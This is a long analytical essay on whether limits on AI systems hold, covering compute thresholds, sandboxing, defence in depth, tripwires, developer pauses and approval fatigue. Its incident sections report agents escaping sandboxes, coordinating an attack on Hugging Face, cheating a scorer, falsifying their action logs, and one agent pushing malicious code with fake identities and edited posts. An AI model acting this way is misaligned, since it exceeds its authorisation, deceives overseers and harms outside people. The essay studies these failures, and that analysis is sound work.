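A threshold counted in operations goes out of date too. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take an eighth as many in two years, or 1.25 × 10²⁵, far below California's threshold.

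The Chinese company DeepSeek has published enough about its V3 model for anyone to estimate the computation behind it. The usual rule multiplies six operations by the number of parameters in use and the number of tokens in the training data:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is a third of the European threshold. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which it made from V3 with comparatively little further training. It reported that R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, then one of the strongest models available, on mathematics and programming tests.

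DeepSeek also used R1 to demonstrate distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. It prepared about 800,000 examples with R1's help and trained several smaller models on them. One of these, with 32 billion parameters, gained much of R1's skill without repeating R1's training. It solved 72.6% of the problems from a difficult mathematics competition, compared with 63.6% for OpenAI's o1-mini.

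Models can also make up for less training with more computation at run time. R1 and o1 write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and they generally do better when they write more. A model that is harmless when it runs for a minute can therefore be dangerous when it runs for a week, or when a thousand copies work together, even though its training computation is unchanged.

These gaps matter less if the threshold only decides which models get a closer look. The European Commission, for example, can change the threshold of 10²⁵ operations and can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk. A hard cap like Aguirre's has no second check for models that fall below it.

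### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI had meant to confine the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), each agent worked in its own sandbox, and agents on different tasks were supposed to have no contact with one another. Agents in the test were also not supposed to reach the internet, but they could fetch ordinary software packages from a library inside the company because their work required some of them.

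In the test, called ExploitGym, agents try to break into practice software and bring back a string of characters as proof. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to find out what the models could do.

The confinement had already failed during training. In May, an agent that needed a file it couldn't reach left a note asking other agents for it. By the end of the month, agents were exchanging messages through the shared library and had reached the internet. In late June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity. Staff traced it to the test, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the test. In early July, the agents' activity crashed the library. OpenAI then closed the routes it had found and resumed testing on July 7. The next day, agents were leaving messages in a slightly different form and had found another way onto the internet, much as one would expect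 from Yudkowsky's argument.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, to investigate what happened over the following days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Between July 11 and July 13, agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

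The agents were mostly trying to pass the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Many agents had already worked out the required string of characters by cheating. But they believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it, so they looked for information about the program that would help them fool it. OpenAI's version of the program didn't check this. The agents could have submitted their strings days earlier, and the attack gained them nothing.

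Many of the agents also recognised that the attack was outside their task. One stopped because the instructions covered only a practice target, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO". Some refused to take part. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and found that more than 90% soon joined it. OpenAI's intended boundary, which allowed attacks only on the assigned target, was therefore clear enough for many agents to recognise. But OpenAI relied on network controls to enforce it, and once agents got past those, nothing else in the test confined them to the target.

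The episode also shows that a threshold on training computation leaves out the computation a system uses when it runs. According to OpenAI, the agents that drove the attack used extraordinary amounts of reasoning and pooled the computing power of separate tests by sharing discoveries.

METR's findings are limited because its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, covered mainly the week up to July 13, and relied heavily on AI agents that they call "often-unreliable" to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI also set the scope and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

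### An open door in a British test

Later the same month, agents in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, attacked real people and organisations without breaking out of the test environment. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. It assumed the agents would use the internet only for the task.

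In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions that went beyond the task. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of these, both in a single run. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took the other 17, in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. That rate isn't a good estimate of how often Mythos 5 misbehaves, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent.

That agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to press one of them to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also left messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used its accounts. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

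The sandbox around AISI's own systems held, though no agent tried to break out of it. The institute had put no technical barrier between the agents and the rest of the internet, and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and says it didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. Some task descriptions were also faulty and made the challenge look impossible to solve without going beyond it, but agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

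The institute can't yet say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or to what extent it still thought it was in an exercise. This matters for judging the model's intentions but makes little difference to judging the boundary, because if the maintainer had accepted the code, the project's users would have been in danger whatever the agent believed.

### Adding more layers

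If every boundary can fail, people can use several and hope that they don't all fail at once. Safety engineers call this defence in depth and rely on it in nuclear plants and elsewhere. Dung and Mai give the example of ten layers that each fail 10% of the time. If the layers fail independently, all ten will fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, the risk is still 10%, the same as with one layer.

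Most real sets of layers fall somewhere in between. Let *c* be the probability of a shared cause that defeats every layer at once, and let *q* be the probability that a given layer fails when the shared cause is absent. With *n* layers,

probability that all fail = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *q*ⁿ

Suppose the shared cause accounts for half of each layer's 10% chance of failure, so that *c* is 5%. Then *q*, the chance that a layer fails when the shared cause is absent, is about 5.3%. All three layers fail together about 5.01% of the time, fifty times the 0.1% rate for independent layers. Adding seven more layers would lower the rate only to 5%, so finding and removing the shared cause would reduce it far more.

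In the Hugging Face case, the protections meant to keep agents away from the internet and away from each other both depended on the shared library, so they were not independent. Records of what agents did can be another shared weakness, because monitors that read the same false record will all miss the same action. Some agents learned to falsify the record of their own actions. METR found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, though all the falsifications it saw were small in scale.

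The purchasing assistant could have the same problem. Suppose the cap, the manager's weekly review and an automatic alarm all rely on the assistant's own total of what it has spent. If the total is wrong, all three fail. The office could make the alarm independent by having it read the bank statement instead.

Even independent layers may not stop a system that keeps trying. If 1,200 agents each make one independent attempt against layers that fail together 0.1% of the time, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%. Agents that share what they learn may have an even higher chance.

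Dung and Mai looked for shared failures among seven ways of making AI safe. They considered seven possible failure conditions, including sudden jumps in ability, systems that learn early in training to pretend to be aligned, and collusion between systems. Training on human feedback, training on feedback from another AI, and using a weaker system to supervise a stronger one share at least five of these conditions, largely because all three build on the same basic training process. Using all three would therefore add less protection than it seems to.

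A more promising pair combines debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, with a method that reads and adjusts a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Debate could expose a system that might trick the second method by pretending to be aligned. Debaters might collude, a risk the second method avoids because it doesn't involve several AI systems. But both still depend on the model safely applying what it learned in training to new situations. Of the seven methods, only the Scientist AI avoids that dependence, and Dung and Mai expect it to be much less capable than ordinary systems for the foreseeable future.

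These are judgments about how the methods work, not measurements of how often they fail together. Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory, and apart from the Scientist AI, it concerns methods for shaping a system's behaviour more than limits on what it can do. But the general point also applies to limits. Data filtering and a filter on a model's answers could both fail because their designers overlooked the same danger. Adding more of the same filtering may not help much either. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) found that extra filtering reduced harmful answers only up to a point, though the study identified harm largely by keywords.

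Evidence also suggests that further layers would have helped OpenAI. When the company repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT, the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by more than a hundredfold in some cases. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. It had not applied these protections to the original test. OpenAI's estimate concerns an attack it had already studied, so the monitors might do worse against an unfamiliar one.

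The defences that did work in July belonged to other people and didn't depend on the tester's own software or assumptions. Hugging Face noticed the intruders and cut off their access without knowing where they came from, and in the British test a maintainer unconnected with the institute rejected the code. OpenAI now recommends several independent controls for each security objective. Perez would go further and prepare fallbacks that don't rely on AI, for cases where people can't stop a system in time. For the office, this might be a paper list of suppliers and their phone numbers.

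### Boundaries that can hold

Some boundaries are much easier to defend because they leave a system very little to choose from. Suppose the purchasing tool can only pick one of 200 items, one of three suppliers and a quantity from 1 to 50. It has 30,000 possible answers, and none of them is a lease, a threat or a plan to make the tool an agent. If the most expensive item costs $80, no order can cost more than $4,000. The manager can work out this limit without knowing the tool's goals or how capable it is. The limit would also hold for a superintelligence, as long as those answers were its only way of affecting anything.

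Narrow systems such as route planners and chess programs are safe in much the same way. A chess program may play far better than any person, but it can only produce legal moves. People can still misuse a narrow system if its subject is dangerous. In 2022, researchers at a drug company described changing a program for designing harmless medicines so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalizing it. The program was still working entirely within its subject when it proposed, in under six hours, 40,000 molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic, including known chemical weapons.

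A boundary also holds better if it limits the quantity people care about and something outside the system enforces it. The office could replace the assistant's spending cap with a prepaid card and load $500 onto it each week. The card has no credit, so the assistant can't spend more than the balance, however it divides its orders. The card doesn't restrict promises to pay later, so the office would also need a rule that only the manager can sign contracts, and would have to tell suppliers about it.

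Physical separation removes a connection, so nobody has to decide correctly what may pass through it. OpenAI moved toward this after the intrusion by initially blocking all outgoing network traffic from the affected research environment and removing the shared library. Staff could instead copy the software a test needs onto a disconnected machine before the test begins. AISI still allows internet access where a test needs it, but now requires an active justification each time.

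People can carry software across a physical gap, however. Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, reached the controllers of an Iranian uranium enrichment plant that had no internet connection, probably on a USB drive. A disconnected AI system would first have to get someone to carry something out for it. That is a real obstacle, and it gives people a chance to inspect whatever leaves.

How much usefulness a system loses when it is disconnected depends on what it is for. A machine used to search for new alloys or test a risky model loses little. A purchasing assistant could still compare last month's price lists, but it couldn't find out whether a supplier still had paper in stock, and someone would have to place every order by hand.

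## Do developers behave as the proposals assume?

Even a prepaid card limits the purchasing assistant only if somebody sets it up and leaves it in place. Most of the proposals assume that developers will want the limit, configure it correctly, keep the settings the theory requires, and stop when an alarm goes off. A company with no rivals could still fail to do any of these, because its customers, investors and staff would want results.

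### Wanting the box

In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analyse ways to control an "Oracle AI", which acts on the world only by answering questions. They find that even careful people could have difficulty keeping such a system confined with these methods, but they say little about whether people would want to confine it.

Commercial developers often have good reasons not to behave as the proposals assume. For example, the makers of a purchasing assistant would connect it to the internet even if they had no competitors, because customers want current prices.

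By 2026, this kind of access was routine even in research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that after the intrusion into Hugging Face, the company halted work in its research clusters wherever a frontier model could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. The company then reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume. OpenAI had been monitoring the runs it considered riskiest, but not all the runs in which models used tools.

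Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI agents searching live federal websites that summer did things nobody had asked them to do. Some found developer keys for Department of Education data. Others took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. OpenAI found no sign that they had disclosed anything secret, but was worried enough to warn the agencies.

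OpenAI has since moved towards confining its models, though mainly during training. Under a policy it published on November 18, it trains frontier models in environments without live internet access. Once a model enters internal use, however, staff can give it wider access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. At that stage, OpenAI relies more on alignment, system-level protections and live monitoring.

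That isn't necessarily careless, since a programming assistant has to see the code to fix it. But an argument that a boxed system is safe applies only until developers open the box, and they decide when to do that.

### Setting it up correctly

Developers who want a barrier can still build it badly. In July 2026, the news agency Anadolu reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. One model, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

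OpenAI had a similar failure on September 20, two months after the Hugging Face intrusion and a month after it had described its stronger safeguards. A research model in training found a configuration error in the handling of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and used it to gain limited internet access. Engineers who cut a machine off from the web can easily overlook DNS and leave the lookups working, and a program can hide messages in them.

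OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. According to the company's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and misconfigurations in OpenAI's own services. They used these to escape their sandboxes, move between systems, reach the live internet and communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from.

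One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), Brotli's developers had corrected the mistake in their source code in February, before anyone knew that it was a security problem. But they hadn't released a new version, so even an engineer who had installed the latest official release would still have been running the flawed code.

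Two outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, reported on October 22 that an earlier pilot review had uncovered several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified the fixes.

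These cases don't show how often developers make such mistakes. They come from companies that looked for problems and published what they found, and nobody has published the number of tests that went without problems. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, but it has also been reviewing its models' activity unusually widely since July.

Even if each test environment had only a 1% chance of a serious configuration error, a company with 200 independent environments would have an 87% chance of at least one. Agents that search for a way out are good at finding such errors. Perez argues that people should treat failure in complex, tightly coupled systems as normal. On that view, a safety case that needs every setting to be right is weak. Calling an incident a misconfiguration can obscure this weakness by suggesting that the design was sound and someone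 made a mistake.

### Leaving the settings alone

A correctly built limit often depends on a number that developers can change. With a quantilizer, for example, developers can get better results by lowering *q*, the fraction of top-scoring actions it chooses from, but each halving of *q* doubles the upper bound on risk.

Suppose the savings from the office manager's possible orders follow a bell curve with an average of $100 and a standard deviation of $30, and one in a million of those orders would be catastrophic. The developers start with *q* = 0.01 and halve it in each of the next five versions.

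| *q* | Average saving per order | Highest risk the guarantee allows per order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $180 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.005 | $187 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 0.0025 | $193 | 1 in 2,500 |
| 0.00125 | $199 | 1 in 1,250 |
| 0.000625 | $205 | 1 in 625 |
| 0.0003125 | $210 | about 1 in 312 |

The last version saves 17% more than the first, but its risk limit is 32 times as high. Across 1,000 orders, that raises the limit from about 10% to about 96%. No single step looks reckless, because each one brings a few dollars more per order, which the sales team can see at once, and doubles a risk that nobody has observed.

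The actual risk may be well below the limit, but ordinary testing won't determine whether it is. Even if the final version were as dangerous as its guarantee allows, there would be about a 73% chance of getting through 100 trial orders without a catastrophe.

A penalty for impact can fail more suddenly. In the earlier example, a penalty weight of 10 led the assistant to place an ordinary order rather than sign a two-year contract. If the developers halve the weight to 5, the order is worth 4.875 and the contract 4.5, so the assistant still places the order, and the developers may conclude that the old weight was needlessly strict. If they halve it again to 2.5, the order is worth about 4.94 and the contract 5.75, so the assistant signs the contract.

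An impact budget, which caps the impact of each decision instead of penalising it, can drift in the same way. Suppose the cap starts at 0.1 and the developers raise it by a fifth each time it blocks something a customer wanted. After nine increases the cap exceeds 0.5, the contract's measured impact, so the assistant can sign the contract even though nobody decided that it should sign contracts.

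These examples are invented, but Anthropic recently had to choose a real setting of this kind. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that after training a model that "advances the frontier", the company will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make later models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The wait is a first step towards a speed limit on AI systems that improve their own successors.

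Amodei himself recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, as UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) points out. Anthropic's own wait is less than a quarter of what its chief executive recommends. UNN attributes the difference to pressure from competitors and investors. Competition probably explains a good part of it, since Amodei wants the law to require the longer wait of every leading developer, but the pressure from investors would remain even without competitors.

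Both the rule's scope and the length of the wait can change. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post on techtrenches.dev, notes that the rule exempts work on alignment, security and safety, and that Anthropic decides what counts as such work. A project that teaches a model to find flaws in code could plausibly be either exempt or covered. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and says the company may lengthen the wait.

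Settings can also become stricter. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as its Sol models. It estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored activity. OpenAI accepted this substantial overhead before any law required it to. But it took an intrusion into another company to prompt the change, whereas a setting can loosen without any incident. A developer could guard against gradual loosening by publishing the original number and giving the power to change it to people who aren't responsible for sales.

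### Stopping when the alarm goes off

Bostrom worried that developers would respond to a triggered tripwire by making a token change and switching the system back on. Conitzer's proof also assumes that people will stop creating stronger AI once his valve has been triggered. A simple calculation shows how much can depend on what developers do next.

Suppose a system is dangerous and a test catches dangerous systems 90% of the time. If the developers abandon any system that fails, they release this one 10% of the time. Now suppose they patch it after each failure and test again until it passes, and that each patch truly fixes the problem half the time. The first test still misses 10%. Of the 90% it catches, half remain dangerous after the patch, and the second test misses a tenth of those, which adds 4.5%. The third adds about 2%, and so on. In general,

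probability of releasing a dangerous system = *m* / (1 − (1 − *m*)(1 − *f*))

where *m* is the probability that the test misses the danger and *f* is the probability that a patch works. With *m* = 0.1 and *f* = 0.5, the result is 18%. If patches work only one time in ten, it is 53%. The test is exactly as accurate as before, and the developers have never released a system that failed it.

The formula assumes that each test result is independent of the earlier ones. If a test that caught a flaw once would always catch it again, the chance of releasing a dangerous system stays at 10% however many times the developers retry. But a patch can also make a system pass the test without removing the danger. If half the patches fix the danger and the other half only hide it from the test, the developers release a dangerous system 55% of the time.

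Developers need not scrap every system that sets off an alarm, just as engineers repair aircraft and return them to service. Allowing only one retry would hold the figure to 14.5% in the original example. Adding a second, independent test that also catches 90% of dangerous systems, and requiring a pass on both, would lower it to 2% even with unlimited retries. Finding out why a system failed before patching it should also help, because it makes a true fix more likely.

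In June, OpenAI's on-call staff saw a warning about agents' activity and advised that the test could continue. Under new rules the company described in August, staff are expected to pause the activity if monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

OpenAI also built what it calls a Control Room, which can halt a research job's further output within 35 seconds of a stop order. The control sits in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each research team to write its own off switch. But OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring surfaces a concern, and staff then have another 30 minutes to judge it, so an agent might carry on for about an hour before anyone orders a stop.

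### What the companies' own rules promise

Leading developers have written down in advance what should make them stop or add safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds. A system with "High" capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, needs sufficient safeguards before release. A system with "Critical" capability, which could open entirely new routes, also needs them during development.

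A company can weaken its own safety rules because of its rivals. OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, although OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and must announce the adjustment. In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. Neither exception would be needed if every developer had accepted the same limit and kept to it.

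Other changes have nothing to do with rivals. The thresholds in OpenAI's 2025 framework cover biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework and now handles it through rules on how its models behave and how customers may use them. It also listed several abilities for further research without yet giving them thresholds, including deliberately underperforming on tests and undermining safeguards. It said it tracks only risks that meet certain criteria, including being measurable. That rule is sensible for running a test programme, but hiding abilities makes a system both dangerous and hard to measure, so the rule leaves some of the most relevant dangers without thresholds.

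A company may also rewrite its rules once they start to constrain it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was revising its safety framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, most of which dated from 2023. The timing may look suspicious, but the changes OpenAI announced alongside the revision were additional safeguards. Rules written before the systems existed may need correcting, and whether a revision tightens or loosens them matters more than the fact that they were revised.

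WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes three reasons Amodei gives for rejecting a full halt. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes it can be built safely. Only the first concerns rivals. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. That promise depends on the developers' own judgment, and people who have spent years building something are poorly placed to recognize that it can't be made safe.

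### The pauses of 2026

AI companies have shown more restraint since July than many of their critics would have predicted. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. It cited the Hugging Face intrusion and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have Critical capability in cybersecurity. In Astra's case, a tripwire worked roughly as its designers intended. OpenAI determined on August 7 that Astra might have crossed the Critical threshold, and it then required monitoring whenever Astra used tools.

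OpenAI kept its largest planned training run of this type on hold while researchers ran smaller ones to check the model's behaviour and the safeguards. It restarted the large run on August 28. Much of the work on Astra also had to wait until it met the new security standard, and safety and alignment research went first.

The September pause was broader. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after the model in training exploited the DNS error. Condon quotes OpenAI's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and its expectation that it would have to pause again. OpenAI resumed on October 1, after repairing the flaws its own agents had found, barring internet access, and improving its monitoring and its means of shutting systems down.

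OpenAI looked for unknown weaknesses instead of closing only the one that the model had used, which is encouraging. It says its testers found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the monitors, but this leaves open whether more difficult routes exist. OpenAI also decided for itself when it had done enough, and it announced the restart on October 23, three weeks after it happened.

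OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned an October release, but the *Wall Street Journal* reported on September 28 that the company was shelving the model. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), a report in the Brazilian magazine Exame, says that OpenAI wanted more time to meet its safety criteria.

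OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra for professional use on November 17, seven weeks after the report that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The delay may have given OpenAI time to repair the system, as a good tripwire should, or OpenAI may have retried the tests until a version passed. To tell which happened, an outsider would need to know how many versions OpenAI tested, what it changed between them, and whether the later tests were new.

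Anthropic delayed work without an incident prompting it. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and said Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. UNN reported that the company also postponed the full internal use of one frontier model and suspended the general release of new ones.

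UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues during the pause, which Amodei acknowledges will make up for some of the lost time. But dozens of engineers have moved from making models more capable to safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees are following them. Anthropic has also fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. The scale of these changes suggests that the company wanted more than publicity.

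techtrenches.dev doubts that the pause amounts to much. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and Anthropic decides when its safeguards are ready. The company released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in early November, so the products that bring in revenue kept arriving. The post does concede that Anthropic moved something, because the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed in October, had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

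Outsiders could check more than the post suggests. METR has already reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff to study how quickly its models are improving, and evaluators with that kind of access could also inspect a training schedule. The objection about cost is harder to answer. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Part of the rise may have come from funds that had to buy the stock because it was joining an index, but investors evidently didn't regard a six-week delay as a serious loss. The delay is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if a stop threatened most of its income.

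Amodei, however, calls a six-week wait "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If rivals accepted the same limit, most of the disadvantage of waiting would disappear, and a company willing to wait six weeks under competition might wait much longer. This supports the proposals, because some of what looks like unwillingness to stop is fear of being overtaken, and agreement would remove that fear.

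Even with agreement, the systems would still be valuable to the companies themselves. Exame reports that Axios interviewed more than two dozen people who knew of discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. Employees said that the next models were better than every released system at mathematics, science and AI research, but had become harder to control in internal tests. The options discussed included keeping future models inside the laboratories and halting the training of still more advanced ones. Neither company had announced such a decision for its whole next generation of models.

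Not releasing a model protects customers, but Anthropic told Axios that it doesn't remove the risk. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were never on sale. An unreleased model can also become harder to switch off as its developers come to rely on it. OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. If a flaw then turned up in those models, halting them would also disable part of OpenAI's defence.

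## Do limits survive use after release?

Customers may weaken a limit even if the developer built it well and never loosened it. Suppose the purchasing assistant comes with a rule that the office manager must approve every order. She can approve orders without reading them or connect the assistant to services its developers never tested it with. The office can also come to rely on the assistant so heavily that nobody wants to switch it off.

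### Why users might prefer agents

The independent researcher Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people won't limit AI systems to giving advice, partly because waiting for a person to act on the advice is slow. If the assistant takes 30 seconds to prepare an order and the manager takes 30 seconds to approve it, each order takes a minute. An assistant ten times as fast would cut this to 33 seconds, but no improvement to the assistant could bring it below 30. As systems get faster, the person accounts for a larger share of the delay.

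In some fields, keeping a person involved eventually makes the results worse as well. Gwern describes chess tournaments in which people play with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern's other reason is that agents learn better because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose the manager approves any order below a certain price between $0 and $1,000, and the assistant has to find that price to the nearest dollar. It needs ten questions if it always asks about the middle of the remaining range, but it will typically need more than a thousand of her past decisions if it can only study a random collection of them. Similarly, the Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, but it became better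 than any person only by playing against itself.

The essay also gives a short proof that the best agent can't be worse than the best tool, since an agent that never acts is just a tool. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

Most of Gwern's essay predates GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and events since then support its argument about speed better than its argument about learning. GPT-3 and its successors got most of their ability from predicting text that people had already written. Critics of Gwern therefore argue that most of an AI system's ability comes from prediction on fixed data, and that an agent is a large predictor with a comparatively small addition. DeepSeek's R1 is consistent with this view, though the addition greatly improved its mathematics and programming.

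If the critics are right, a pure predictor could keep much of an agent's intelligence, which helps the case for proposals like the Scientist AI. But it would also be hard to keep the system a pure predictor once customers have it, because adding a thin layer of software that acts on its predictions takes little work. Programmers reportedly connected GPT-3 to a computer's command line within weeks of getting access to it.

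Gwern also uses "agent" very broadly, counting a network's choice of which part of a picture to examine, or which examples to train on, as an action. Developers could allow such choices and still forbid a system from sending money. Trading firms already run highly autonomous programs that can take only a narrow range of actions.

Gwern's prediction about what people choose has held up well among programmers. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys by the website Stack Overflow in which 31% of developers used AI agents in 2025 and 59% did in April 2026. The second survey was smaller, so the exact increase is uncertain. Gwern grants that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

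### What a ban on agents would cost

The strength of that pressure depends partly on how much people give up by using tools. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, estimates this for a whole economy. It compares a Tool World, where AI only assists people, with an Agent World, where AI can replace them. Output in the two worlds is

Tool World: *Y* = *K*^α × (*A* × *H*)^(1 − α)

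Agent World: *Y* = *K*^α × (*A* × (*H* + ω*N*))^(1 − α)

Here *K* is physical capital, *A* the level of technology, *H* the number of human workers and *N* the number of AI agents. One agent does the work of ω people, and α is 0.35. If 50 agents that each do the work of two people join 100 human workers, the effective workforce doubles. With the same capital and technology, output is multiplied by 2^0.65, an increase of about 57%.

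Some of the extra output pays for more computing power, which runs more agents. Agents also do research, which raises *A*. In the Tool World, AI makes each human researcher 10% to 90% more productive, but the number of people still limits growth.

Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times for the years 2025 to 2045, drawing the uncertain quantities at random from wide ranges, such as 1 to 10 for ω.

| | Mean annual growth | Median annual growth |
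|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% |

By 2045, the Agent World's economy is on average about 3.6 times as large as the Tool World's. A few runs with explosive growth account for much of that difference. At the median growth rates, the Agent World's economy would be only about 1.7 times as large, and the Tool World grew faster in about 2% of the runs.

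These figures are closer to an upper limit on the cost of a restriction than to a forecast. The model assumes that agents are safe and can replace people perfectly, and that the change causes no disruption. It also defines the Tool World as one where the human population holds back growth, so the direction of the result is unsurprising.

Even so, Sytsma finds that the restriction could be worthwhile. To justify the restriction, its safety and other benefits over the 20 years would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times a year's GDP, depending on people's attitude to risk. If a catastrophe would cost as much as 100 years of GDP, a restriction that made it three percentage points less likely would be worth more than that. When Sytsma let the difference in growth continue after 2045, the required benefit rose to between 2.4 and 7.7 times a year's GDP.

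But an office that buys an AI assistant and lets it act freely gets all the time saved and bears almost none of the risk of a catastrophe, so it may drop a restriction that is well worth keeping for society as a whole.

A compromise may not relieve the pressure much. In the model, the largest gains come only when agents make up more than 90% of the research workforce, and economies where they make up less than a quarter grow only slightly faster than the Tool World. If the model is right, a rule that kept people in half of the research jobs would give up most of the benefit, and each step towards removing people would make the next more attractive.

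### Approvals that nobody reads

Requiring a person's approval is a natural way to keep some control over an agent. Suppose the purchasing assistant asks the manager for 200 approvals a day. At 30 seconds each, they take her 100 minutes. If one action in 2,000 is bad, she will see a bad one about every ten working days, and the other 1,999 requests will have led her to think that reading them is a waste of time.

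Programmers who use AI agents already face this problem, which they call approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show that users are careless.

In a more telling experiment described in the same post, a research firm paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent and at some point replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. At the 5% rate, the office manager would catch one bad action every 200 working days and spend about 333 hours on approvals in that time.

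The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less about the damage. They also knew they were being evaluated, though not for what, which might have made them more careful. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, because it used these findings to justify interrupting its customers less often.

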